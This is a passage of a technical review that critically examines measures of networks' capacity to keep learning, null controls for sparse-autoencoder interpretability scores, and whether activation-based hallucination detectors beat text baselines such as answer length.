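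| Indicator | Slowly changing regression | Shuffled MNIST | Shuffled FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation readiness | 0.987 | 0.906 | 0.971 |
| Squared gradient norm | not reported | not reported | 0.965 |
| Effective feature rank | 0.698 | 0.858 | 0.889 |
| Hessian rank | 0.734 | 0.821 | 0.852 |
| Share of active units | 0.671 | 0.346 | 0.534 |

Feature rank did fairly well on the two image tasks. The share of active units did badly, but its score of 0.346 doesn't prove that the correlation was reversed. The scoring counts ties as errors, and checkpoints can easily have the same share of active units. Ranking the checkpoints by age would have been a useful baseline, since their ability to learn mostly declined after an early rise.

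Optimisation readiness is the researchers' own metric:

readiness = (‖g‖² / L) × ‖g‖² / (‖g‖² + V)

where g is the gradient on the new task, L is the loss and V is the variance of the gradient between batches. A small step of gradient descent lowers the loss by roughly the learning rate times ‖g‖², so the first factor is almost the quantity that the metric has to predict. A high score for one step is therefore unsurprising, though the metric also scored 0.977 and 0.899 for 100 steps on the first two tasks. On FashionMNIST it barely beat the squared gradient norm. It also needs labelled data from the new task, and anyone who has those data can copy the network and train it for 100 steps.

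Wang and colleagues also prove that a high feature rank doesn't guarantee learning. In one construction, a network has an effective rank of n − 2 on n inputs, close to the maximum, but every hidden unit outputs zero on two of those inputs. The network's output weights start at zero, and if the new task requires different answers for those two inputs, the weights never change.

### Indicators that disagree

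Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2026), in *Load Balancing Neurons*, compared several indicators on the same training runs. Across eight methods for learning CIFAR-100 a few classes at a time, those that left more dormant units tended to have smaller weights (Spearman correlation −0.95). They attribute this to weight decay, which shrinks dormant units' weights unopposed because those units receive no gradient. On a sequence of ImageNet tasks, effective rank was much lower for ordinary training than for the better methods, but it didn't separate the methods on CIFAR-100.

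*PRIME* (2026), which trains groups of drones to provide emergency communications, reports a similar conflict. About 40–45% of units were dormant under a standard method, compared with 10–18% under PRIME, but the standard method had the higher feature rank. A variant of PRIME had almost the same share of dormant units as the full method but performed worse.

Robine and colleagues favour the firing rate, the share of inputs for which a unit is active. A unit that is always active separates inputs no better than a dead one, but a count of dormant units doesn't include it. To test this idea, they adjusted each unit's threshold to keep its firing rate near 50%, which raised accuracy on the ImageNet tasks from 88.8% to 89.8%. But their most accurate network on those tasks had firing rates spread from 0 to 100%, and pushing them towards 50% lowered its accuracy by half a percentage point, so a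 balanced firing rate isn't a universal explanation either.

Combining many indicators doesn't guarantee a good prediction. In *When does a network's training history predict its future learning*, Hofmann and Mäder (2026) trained copies of small networks for 100 updates on new tasks and tried to predict how quickly the loss would fall. Their baseline model used 748 features, including weight norms, ranks, activation statistics and the current loss on the new task. On six held-out networks, its typical error was 1.33 times the standard deviation of the results in the fitting data, so always predicting the average might have worked better. Adding a summary of each network's training history increased the error by 21%, but the uncertainty was large. They estimate that reliably detecting a 10% improvement would take about 200 to 275 test networks.

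## Do interpretability scores distinguish trained networks from random ones?

The usual quality scores for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are often about the same for trained networks and networks with random weights. A good score therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found something the network learned. But similar scores don't mean that SAEs find nothing real, because a random network passes on structure from its inputs that an SAE can find. Some tests of how features affect a network's output, or of how abstract the features are, do distinguish trained networks from random ones, but researchers have tried these tests in far fewer settings.

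### Testing a method on a network that learned nothing

Suppose a method produces an explanation of how a network recognises dogs. A researcher can run the same method on a copy of the network with random weights, which can't recognise dogs. If the resulting explanation scores just as well, the score is no evidence that the trained network learned anything about dogs. This test, called a null control, also gives a better reference point than guessing. If the trained network scores 0.85, the random one 0.80 and guessing 0.50, training accounts for at most a small part of the apparent success.

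The best-known early example concerns saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect a classifier's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues randomised the classifiers' weights and found that some maps still looked plausible. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists similar failures for probes, SAEs and methods for finding the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour.

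### How researchers score an SAE

An SAE's encoder computes which features are active and how strongly. Its decoder has one direction for each feature and adds up the directions of the active features to rebuild the activation.

Explained variance measures how accurate the rebuilt activations are:

explained variance = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

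If the two averages are 2 and 10, the explained variance is 0.8. A perfect SAE scores 1, and always guessing the mean activation scores 0.

Loss recovered measures how well the network still works with the rebuilt activations. Suppose a language model's loss is normally 3.0, rises to 8.0 when a layer's activations are replaced with zeros, and is 3.5 when they are replaced with the SAE's rebuilt ones. The SAE then recovers (8.0 − 3.5) / (8.0 − 3.0), or 90%, of the loss. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports 79% for a one-layer language model with 4,096 features, and 94.5% with 131,072.

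Neither score shows whether a person could understand the features. For that, researchers use automated interpretability scores:

1. Collect passages of text that activate a feature.
2. Ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common.
3. Give a language model only this description and ask it to predict where the feature is active in other text.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

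In a version called detection, the model in step 3 picks out the passages that activate the feature. In another, called fuzzing, it receives passages with some words marked and judges whether those words are the ones that activate the feature. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that describing and scoring 1.5 million features of GPT-2 this way would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. At that price, most researchers could afford to score a random network too.

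### Trained and random versions of Pythia

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and on several altered versions. The table shows what they changed. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token (a word or part of a word) when it enters the network.

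| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Trained | Random, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights |
| Fully re-randomised | Random, with the same mean and variance | Random, with the same mean and variance |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Noise control | New random noise every time a token appears | Trained |

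They scored 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE. In the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control did little better than guessing. The trained and randomised versions were also generally closer to each other in explained variance than either was to the noise control. The gap in interpretability between the trained and randomised versions was wider in the smallest models.

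Loss recovered can't settle the matter. A random network predicts text so badly that its loss is very poor with or without the SAE.

The noise control keeps the trained weights but gives each token a different embedding every time, so no feature can respond to a token consistently. This inconsistency, not a lack of training, explains the control's low score. The control shows that the scoring method can produce low scores. Taken with the other results, it suggests that these scores mostly measure whether activations depend consistently on the text, which they also do in a random network.

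Many features of the random networks respond to a single token. One feature in the untrained version of the largest model, for example, responded to "trainers" and another to "papers". A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* argued that such features explain the similar scores, because "active on this word" is the easiest description for a language model to write and use.

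Heap and colleagues measured this using entropy, which is low when a feature's activity is concentrated on few tokens. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.4. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained networks but tended to stay low in the random ones. The noise control also had high entropy throughout, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of quality. The trained network stood out for a group of features that responded to a variety of tokens and still had accurate descriptions. A layer 8 feature that responded to "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development may be one example.

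An average over 100 features hides this group. A fairer comparison would match features from the two networks by entropy before comparing their interpretability scores.

Bricken and colleagues had already run a null control in 2023 by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model. The SAE again found many single-token features, such as "span" and "file". The other features fired on parts of broad contexts such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of them. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the text alone provides.

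### What a random network preserves

An SAE can find features in a random network because a layer with random weights can preserve features already present in its input. In the example from the first section, the activation (5, 2) is 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (1, 1). Suppose the next layer multiplies it by a matrix of arbitrary, untrained weights with rows (2, 0) and (1, 1). The activation becomes (10, 7), and the two feature directions become (2, 1) and (2, 2). The new activation is 3 × (2, 1) + 2 × (2, 2), so the same two features are active with the same strengths, although their directions have changed.

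Real layers also apply non-linear functions, which complicates this. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found that random layers can make even featureless noise look somewhat sparse. They leave open whether random language models score well mainly because they preserve the structure of text or because they add sparsity of their own.

If preservation is the main reason for the high score, the SAE is describing the random network correctly, because the network does carry information about which word it is reading and the feature for "trainers" does respond to that word. The high score then shows only that a network can score well without training. It gives no reason to think that a trained network's features are unreal, and Heap and colleagues explicitly say they don't claim this.

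This reply is right, but it weakens the usual case for interpretability scores. People usually cite them as evidence that an SAE has revealed what a network learned, and a score that a random network can match is poor evidence of that. Apollo Research's *activation space interpretability may be doomed* makes a related argument that, in trained networks, an SAE fitted only to activations is likely to find features that describe their statistics, whether or not the network's later computations use those features.

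Testing the effects of features avoids part of this problem. Bricken and colleagues point out that their SAE gets no information from the part of the network after the activations, so if a feature's effects match its description, the match must come from the network. They gave Claude, Anthropic's language model, descriptions of features and asked it which words each feature made more likely to come next. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for individual neurons, where guessing would give 50%. The same test on the shuffled network would be a good null control and should give a result close to 50%.

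Null controls may also work better where the useful concepts aren't already visible in the input. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in networks trained on chess games than in random ones. A knight fork, for example, depends on the positions of several pieces, so it can't be identified from a single token.

### When the true features are known

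A positive control instead tests whether a high score means that the SAE has found features that are known to exist. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations of 100 numbers each by adding about 20 of 3,200 random directions. They gave each SAE a dictionary of 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones, so it could in principle have recovered every direction.

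In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. TopK, an SAE design that keeps a fixed number of features active for each input, recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three designs recovered only 7–9%. Explained variance did not reflect this difference, since it was about 71% for all four.

Although the SAEs recovered low percentages of the features, they may have captured much of the activity, because they recovered almost exclusively the most common features. The most common features were active in about one sample in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000. The formula for these frequencies implies that the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity. Missing many rare features would still be a serious failure for a safety researcher looking for one that is rare but dangerous.

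In a second version, all the features were equally common, so rarity can't explain the results. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three designs recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variance. One of them, BatchTopK, matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle).

Explained variance did better on another synthetic benchmark in the paper's appendix, where the correlations between features are more realistic. It ranked the eight SAEs almost exactly by how closely they matched the true features. The only pair in the wrong order differed by 0.002 in explained variance. Explained variance may therefore be useful for judging which of two SAEs is better, even though a value of 0.7 or 0.8 doesn't show that either has found the right features.

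Artificial activations leave out most of what happens in a language model. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) instead built a small language model whose neurons specialise because only a few can be active at once. Researchers can treat these neurons as the correct answer when testing other methods. A transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input, recovered the neurons' directions with 52.6% higher cosine similarity than an SAE trained only on the output. This fits the argument that activations alone are not enough, although the neurons are only a reference and may not be the model's true units.

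### SAEs with random parts

On real language models, Korznikov and colleagues left the network trained and made part of the SAE random. This tests a different claim from the Pythia experiments: whether a good score requires the SAE, rather than the network, to have learned. They used three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, every feature keeps a random direction, and the encoder learns when to activate it.
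- In the soft-frozen decoder, directions can change during training, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- In the frozen encoder, each feature responds to a fixed random pattern in the activations. The SAE learns only the threshold for activating it and the direction it adds.

They compared these with fully trained SAEs on three further tests. Automated interpretability measured the accuracy of predictions made from feature descriptions. Sparse probing picked the single feature that best matched a labelled concept, such as a review's sentiment, and tested how accurately it predicted the label. Causal editing swapped feature values between words such as "Paris" and "Tokyo", then checked whether the model placed Paris in Japan but still gave French as the city's language.

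The paper's headline claim is that the baselines match trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. No single baseline achieved all three scores. The probing score comes from a baseline with a frozen decoder, and the editing score from one with a soft-frozen decoder. The table shows how the results changed as the researchers restricted the directions of one SAE design, BatchTopK, in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google.

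| Directions | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Cosine similarity with start at least 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| At least 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| At least 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Frozen at random | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The soft-frozen decoder is far from fully random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component of 0.6 at right angles to it, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The direction can therefore reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a true feature, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has almost no chance of matching a given feature exactly, but a partial match can still be useful.

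Causal editing scores fell as the limit on learning tightened, so they do seem to reflect what the SAE learned. The drop to 0.56 is larger than it looks, because the score averages success in changing the intended fact and in leaving others alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The fully trained SAE scored 0.22 above that level and the frozen one only 0.06 above it. In a later layer of Gemma, even the fully trained SAE scored just 0.51, so a baseline could nearly match it without changing anything.

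Sparse probing is a more convincing case. Its scores did not decline steadily, and the frozen decoder beat all three soft-frozen ones. The researchers' explanation is that with 73,728 features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance.

Automated interpretability scores can evidently detect some kinds of randomness, but the result depends on which part of the SAE is random. A feature's description is based on when the feature is active, and the encoder can still learn that when the decoder is frozen. When the researchers froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7, whereas trained SAEs averaged 0.90.

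Across three sites in two language models, fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three training runs per SAE, a difference that isn't significant could still be real. It is therefore too strong to say that the baselines as a group match trained SAEs, but the gaps are small enough that a new SAE's probing score means little without a random SAE's score for comparison. These results don't settle whether SAEs are useful for practical tasks.

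### The dead salmon and the random BERT

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "active" spots in its brain. They had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. If 1,000 spots contain only noise, about 50 will pass a test with a 5% false-positive rate.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration with BERT, a language model from 2018, after randomising all its weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for correlations between components of its activations and whether each review was positive. Many were statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and they don't expect the correlations to remain significant after correction.

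Probes are a harder case, because they can predict sentiment from a random network well above chance and no correction will remove that. The words of a review reveal a lot about its sentiment, and a random network preserves some of that information. The paper therefore proposes comparing a trained network with many random copies:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

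With 100 random copies, of which three do at least as well as the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04.

By this test, sentiment probes on the trained BERT were not significantly better than those on random copies at any layer, though all of them easily beat guessing. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, were significantly better only at the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information, but the test didn't show that it is easier to read from them than from random layers.

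A third experiment shows that the conclusion depends on the choice of null. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. They explained about 45% of the variance using the word embeddings alone, and about 38% after the embeddings had passed through random layers. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and the gap was clear by the end of the network. But the random copies kept the trained embeddings, so the 45% is partly a product of training. This null therefore tests only whether the layers add geographical information. Testing whether the model had learned any geography would require randomising the embeddings as well.

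More broadly, the paper proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state what the explanation should predict, what forms it may take and how they will measure its errors. They would then report its uncertainty, compare it with suitable nulls and check whether other explanations fit equally well.

Comparing a trained network with a random one doesn't show whether an explanation has missed part of how the trained network works. Suppose a network makes two copies of its input, A and B, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if either copy is 1. Switching off B changes none of the answers, so A looks like the whole explanation, but the same is true of B when A is switched off. To discover that both matter, a researcher has to set A to 1 while the input is 0, and then do the same with B.

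### Scores that pass, and nulls that are too easy

Some scores do fall when what they measure is missing. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares trained SAEs for an image model with an untrained SAE and with random activations. Two scores based on matching features to labelled concepts dropped sharply in both controls, as did TAPAScore. Another score, MS, barely changed, and CKNNA was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

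Neeraj and Sarkar (2026), in *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?*, ran a similar check on a network that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. They trained SAEs on its activations, on an untrained copy's activations, and on a shuffled version that kept each unit's range of values but destroyed the relationships between units. The last two rows of the table give results for one late layer.

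| Measure | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance left unexplained | 0.6–6.5% | 0.6–3.7% | 2–16% |
| Features that pass a test of their effect on the output | 7.5% | 0.27% | 0.37% |
| Features that pass a test of alignment with known jet properties | 14.8% | 0.05% | 4.1% |

As with Pythia, how well the SAE reconstructed the activations didn't distinguish the trained network from the untrained one. The two networks did differ on the test of effects, which subtracts a feature's contribution from the activations and measures how much the network's outputs change.

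Neeraj and Sarkar's first version of this test was too lenient. It compared the effect of removing each feature with the effect of removing directions chosen uniformly at random, and between 9% and 63% of ordinary features passed instead of the intended 5%. This is probably because the classifier uses only a small part of the activation space, so removing a random direction usually does very little and almost any real feature has a larger effect. They then used a stricter comparison, with random directions that follow the spread of the real activations and features from the shuffled control. Under the lenient version, 58 features passed the test, aligned with jet properties and reappeared when the researchers retrained the SAE. With the stricter comparison and a correction for the thousands of features tested, none passed all three tests.

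## Do internal signals detect false answers better than the text does?

Detectors that read a language model's activations beat some text-based methods at finding false answers. They work best on obscure subjects, where a simple measure of the subject's popularity does nearly as well. But word-overlap labels and badly built datasets have inflated many published results, and answer length often predicts false answers about as well as one of the best-known internal scores. Most of the main studies also leave out an obvious baseline, a classifier trained on the text with the same labels.

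### A probe for true and false statements

Researchers call a fluent but false answer a hallucination. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) argue that a language model's activations should reflect whether a sentence is true, because its truth affects what text is likely to follow. For example, a correction is more likely after "The sun orbits the Earth" than after a true sentence. A model can still produce falsehoods because it writes one word at a time and may begin a sentence that has few true endings, such as "Pluto is the smallest".

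Their probe, SAPLMA, works as follows:

1. Feed a statement to the language model and record one layer's activations at the last token, which gives 4,096 numbers.
2. Pass these numbers to a small network with three hidden layers, which outputs the probability that the statement is true.
3. Train the small network on labelled statements about five topics.
4. Test it on a sixth topic, and repeat until every topic has been the test topic.

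The dataset has 6,084 statements on topics such as cities, animals and chemical elements. For most topics, the researchers created false statements by swapping in a fact about something else, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". True and false statements therefore have the same form and are hard to tell apart by style.

With OPT-6.7b, a language model from Facebook, SAPLMA's average accuracy was 71%. The same classifier trained on BERT's sentence representations reached 54%, as did OPT itself when prompted with a few labelled examples. This is good evidence that SAPLMA used more than wording, although BERT is a much smaller model, and a classifier based on the text representations of a model with more factual knowledge might have done better.

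The 71% is slightly optimistic because it comes from whichever of five layers did best on the test topics. Picking the best layer doesn't affect the comparison with BERT, since even the worst of the five averaged 64%. *LUMOS* (2026) avoids this problem by choosing SAPLMA's layer on separate development data.

### Comparing ten answers

Probes like SAPLMA need labelled examples. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, proposed a score called EigenScore that doesn't. It assumes that a model without the relevant knowledge will give a different answer each time:

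1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. For each answer, record a middle layer's activations at the last token.
3. Compute a 10 by 10 covariance matrix, which shows how similar the ten sets of activations are.
4. Add a small constant to the diagonal, find the eigenvalues λ, and average their logarithms.

EigenScore = (1/K) Σ ln λᵢ

Here K is the number of answers. Suppose there are two, each with a variance of 1. If their covariance is 0.9, the eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1 and the score is −0.83, ignoring the small constant. If their covariance is zero, both eigenvalues are 1 and the score is 0. A higher score means the answers differ more, so they are more likely to be false. The method will miss an error that the model repeats every time. Clipping extreme activations, which should make such errors less common, raised AUROC by only about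 1 percentage point.

As a baseline, Chen and colleagues also measured disagreement from the text, by checking how many words the ten answers share. With LLaMA-7B, EigenScore had an AUROC of 0.81 on each of two datasets that supply a passage to read, compared with 0.78 and 0.76 for word overlap. On two datasets without passages, EigenScore had 0.77 and 0.83, and word overlap had 0.76 and 0.84. EigenScore's largest lead over word overlap, with any model or dataset, was 0.09. Most of its success therefore seems to come from disagreement already visible in the answers.

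### Labels based on word overlap

All these AUROCs depend on how researchers decide which answers are false. Chen and colleagues used two kinds of label, both of which compare the model's answer with a reference answer. One uses a second language model to compare their meanings. The other, which produced the LLaMA-7B figures above, is ROUGE-L. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both answers in the same order, then computes

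ROUGE-L = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the sequence's share of the words in the answer and R is its share of the words in the reference. If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris", P is 1/6, R is 1 and the score is 0.29. With a common cut-off of 0.3, this correct answer counts as false. But if the reference is "12 March 1921", the wrong answer "12 March 1912" scores 0.67 and counts as correct.

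In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) compared ROUGE-L's labels with those of GPT-4o-mini, a language model they prompted to judge whether each answer was correct. They also had people rate 200 answers. By their ratings, only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L labelled false were false, compared with 74% for GPT-4o-mini. Both methods probably make fewer errors on ordinary data, because the researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two disagreed.

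They then scored the same detectors with both sets of labels. The table gives AUROCs for Mistral-7B on NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, where the drops were largest.

| Detector | What it measures | ROUGE labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | How improbable the model found its own words | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| EigenScore | Spread of the activations across ten answers | 0.87 | 0.67 |
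| Effective rank | Number of independent directions in the activations | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | Spread of ten answers across different meanings | 0.84 | 0.73 |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 45.9%, is for perplexity, which uses output probabilities rather than activations. That percentage is also calculated relative to the lower score. As a share of the original score, perplexity's drop is 31% and EigenScore's is 23%. It is fairer to say that EigenScore lost more than half of its advantage over guessing, which scores 0.5.

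The drops were smaller for Llama-3.1-8B. Averaged over three datasets, EigenScore fell from 0.76 to 0.69, while perplexity and semantic entropy rose by about 0.01. When the prompt included five example answers, EigenScore fell only from 0.76 to 0.75. Janiak and colleagues suggest that the examples led the model to answer in the same format as the references, which would reduce ROUGE's errors.

### Answer length as a detector

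False answers tended to be longer than correct ones, so Janiak and colleagues tried detecting them by length alone. The table gives AUROCs averaged over three datasets, using a judge's labels and prompts that included sample answers.

| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| EigenScore | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Length of one answer | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.72 | 0.71 |
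| Variation in length across ten answers | 0.75 | 0.61 |

Semantic entropy beats every length measure on both models. EigenScore does not, but no single length measure beats it on both models either. Choosing the best length measure separately for each model would unfairly favour the baseline, but average length has the same mean score as EigenScore across the two models, 0.72.

EigenScore also correlated with length (0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral), so it may largely measure length. To find out whether it adds anything beyond length, the researchers would have to combine the two and test the combination on new questions.

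Length is partly a real warning sign. When the researchers asked for long answers instead of concise ones, accuracy fell from 70% to 60%. But faulty labels can also make length look more predictive than it is. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers four times added no information, yet it raised the AUROC under ROUGE labels from 0.85 to 0.96 on NQ-Open.

### When the detector and the labels share a bias

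Labelling errors can make a useless detector score higher than a good one. Suppose a test has 100 correct and 100 false answers, and half of each group are long. Length then has an AUROC of 0.5. If the labelling method wrongly marks the 50 long correct answers as false, every answer labelled correct is short and two-thirds of those labelled false are long, so the AUROC of length rises to 0.83. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.8 whose scores don't depend on length falls to 0.70, because a third of the answers labelled false are actually correct.

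If the labelling method instead marked 50 correct answers as false at random, length would still have an AUROC of about 0.5 and the better detector would still rank first, at 0.70. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that label errors independent of the detectors move every AUROC towards 0.5 but, unless the labels are very poor, leave the expected ranking unchanged. Errors that correlate with a detector's score can change the ranking, and collecting more data won't fix it.

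Their experiments with four models and four datasets suggest that this happens in practice. ROUGE-L labels with a cut-off of 0.3 had a rank correlation of −0.6 with answer length, while labels from a language-model judge showed almost no correlation with length. Four people each rated the same 450 answers, and the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another.

Supervised probes can learn the same bias. When Santilli and colleagues trained a probe on word-overlap labels, it mostly learned to estimate answer length from the model's activations. Its output had a rank correlation of −0.7 with length and only 0.1 with the judge's labels. A probe trained on the judge's labels had correlations of 0.0 with length and 0.4 with those labels.

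The two studies differ on how useful length is once the labels improve. In the experiments by Santilli and colleagues, length ranked last under judge labels, probably because they asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", which leaves less variation in length. Janiak and colleagues also counted refusals as false, and a refusal is usually longer than a one-word answer. Length therefore seems to be a useful baseline in only some set-ups, so researchers need to test it in their own.

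### Twenty-two detectors on six datasets

A dataset can inflate a detector's score even if every label is right. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 methods, 12 models and six datasets, but they ran all 22 methods on only one model, Llama-3.3-70B. In four of the datasets, the prompts contain prewritten correct and false answers, so a detector may learn differences in wording unrelated to the model's uncertainty.

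They measured this problem with a text baseline that compares answers with the reference answer and gives rare words more weight. The table shows the AUROC of this baseline and of several detectors on Llama-3.3-70B. HaluEval and TruthfulQA use prewritten answers, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe the answers in HaluBench and RAGTruth as freely generated.

| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
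|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity to reference | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.77 | not applicable |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| EigenScore | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

DRIFT, the researchers' own probe, averages the activations over the answer in each of four upper layers, then applies logistic regression to the differences between layers. Across all 12 models, DRIFT and SAPLMA both averaged 0.88 on HaluBench.

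The text baseline's 0.98 on HaluEval is less damning than it looks, because the baseline uses the reference answers, and anyone who had those wouldn't need a detector. The result shows that false answers differ from the references in wording, but not that a detector without the references could exploit this difference. SAPLMA and most of the other methods evidently didn't, since they scored close to 0.5 on HaluEval. DRIFT's AUROC on HaluEval fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers, which is better evidence, although these answers may also have been harder to classify.

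Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, where the model answers from supplied documents. But their results table gives 0.39 for a method called PRISM and 0.78 for activation variance, a probe trained on how much the activations vary across ten answers. If the 0.78 is correct, an internal signal works fairly well on a dataset they call unsolved. The figures for DRIFT also conflict. Its AUROC on MedHallu, a medical dataset, is 0.55 in the main results and 0.89 in a table meant to verify them, and its AUROC on HaluBench is 0.915 in one table and 0.804 in another.

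The low scores for rival methods are also uncertain. The researchers reimplemented several of them, including SAPLMA, which they reduced to a logistic regression. Their appendix states that they generated all answers without randomness, which would make the ten answers identical and leave EigenScore with no variation to measure. Elsewhere they describe the answers as random samples, but EigenScore's AUROC is exactly 0.50 on three of the four datasets in the table, as it would be if the answers were identical.

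The researchers' own probe is among the winners, which gives them a reason to favour the tests on which it does well. But they report that the older and simpler SAPLMA matches it. They also found that joining the layers' activations without computing differences works just as well, averaging 0.88 on HaluBench.

Two problems make the HaluBench result hard to interpret. First, SAPLMA and DRIFT were trained on HaluBench labels, while the text baseline had no training. A text classifier trained on the same labels might have closed some or all of the gap between 0.77 and 0.91. Second, model size made little difference, with DRIFT scoring 0.90 on both Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-72B (72 billion). If the probes were measuring each model's factual knowledge, scores should have been higher with the larger model, as they were on TruthfulQA (0.81 against 0.65). The probes may instead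 be using features of the text that any competent model represents.

DRIFT also transferred poorly between datasets. After training on HaluBench, it scored no higher than 0.60 on any other dataset. After training on RAGTruth, it scored 0.31 on HaluBench, which is worse than guessing. Anyone using such a probe will probably need labelled answers from their own application.

### Recall and truth

These results may be uneven because activations mainly reflect whether a model is drawing on stored knowledge, and answers that draw on stored knowledge are often right. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by dividing false answers into two kinds. The first kind relies on associations the model has learned. For example, a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is probably relying on a strong association between the two names.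 The second kind is a guess, such as a birthplace for somebody the model has no information about.

In one study, researchers gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 factual prompts. For each false answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They classed the error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. About 16% of LLaMA's errors were associated.

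The table gives the AUROC for separating each kind of error from correct answers. The probe uses the last layer's activations at the final token. The other two signals don't use activations.

| Signal | LLaMA, unassociated | LLaMA, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
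| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

Page views detect unassociated errors well without using the model or its answer. The models seldom answered correctly about obscure subjects, so page views are a good guide to whether they had anything to recall. The probe does better, at 0.93, but a test without this baseline would make the activations seem far more informative than they are.

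The sorting method may exaggerate the difference between the two kinds of error. Cheang and colleagues classed an error as associated when the model's computation resembled that for a correct answer, so those errors would naturally be harder to detect with a probe of the same computation. But page views were not used in the sorting and show the same pattern, which supports the idea that recall matters.

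The conclusion that activations reflect recall "rather than truthfulness" is a little too strong. The probe still scores 0.69 and 0.63 on associated errors, where page views and answer probability are useless, so it must be picking up something else. But a probe this weak would miss many errors or raise many false alarms. These errors matter because they are more common for popular subjects, which people presumably ask about more often.

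### Where internal signals beat the text

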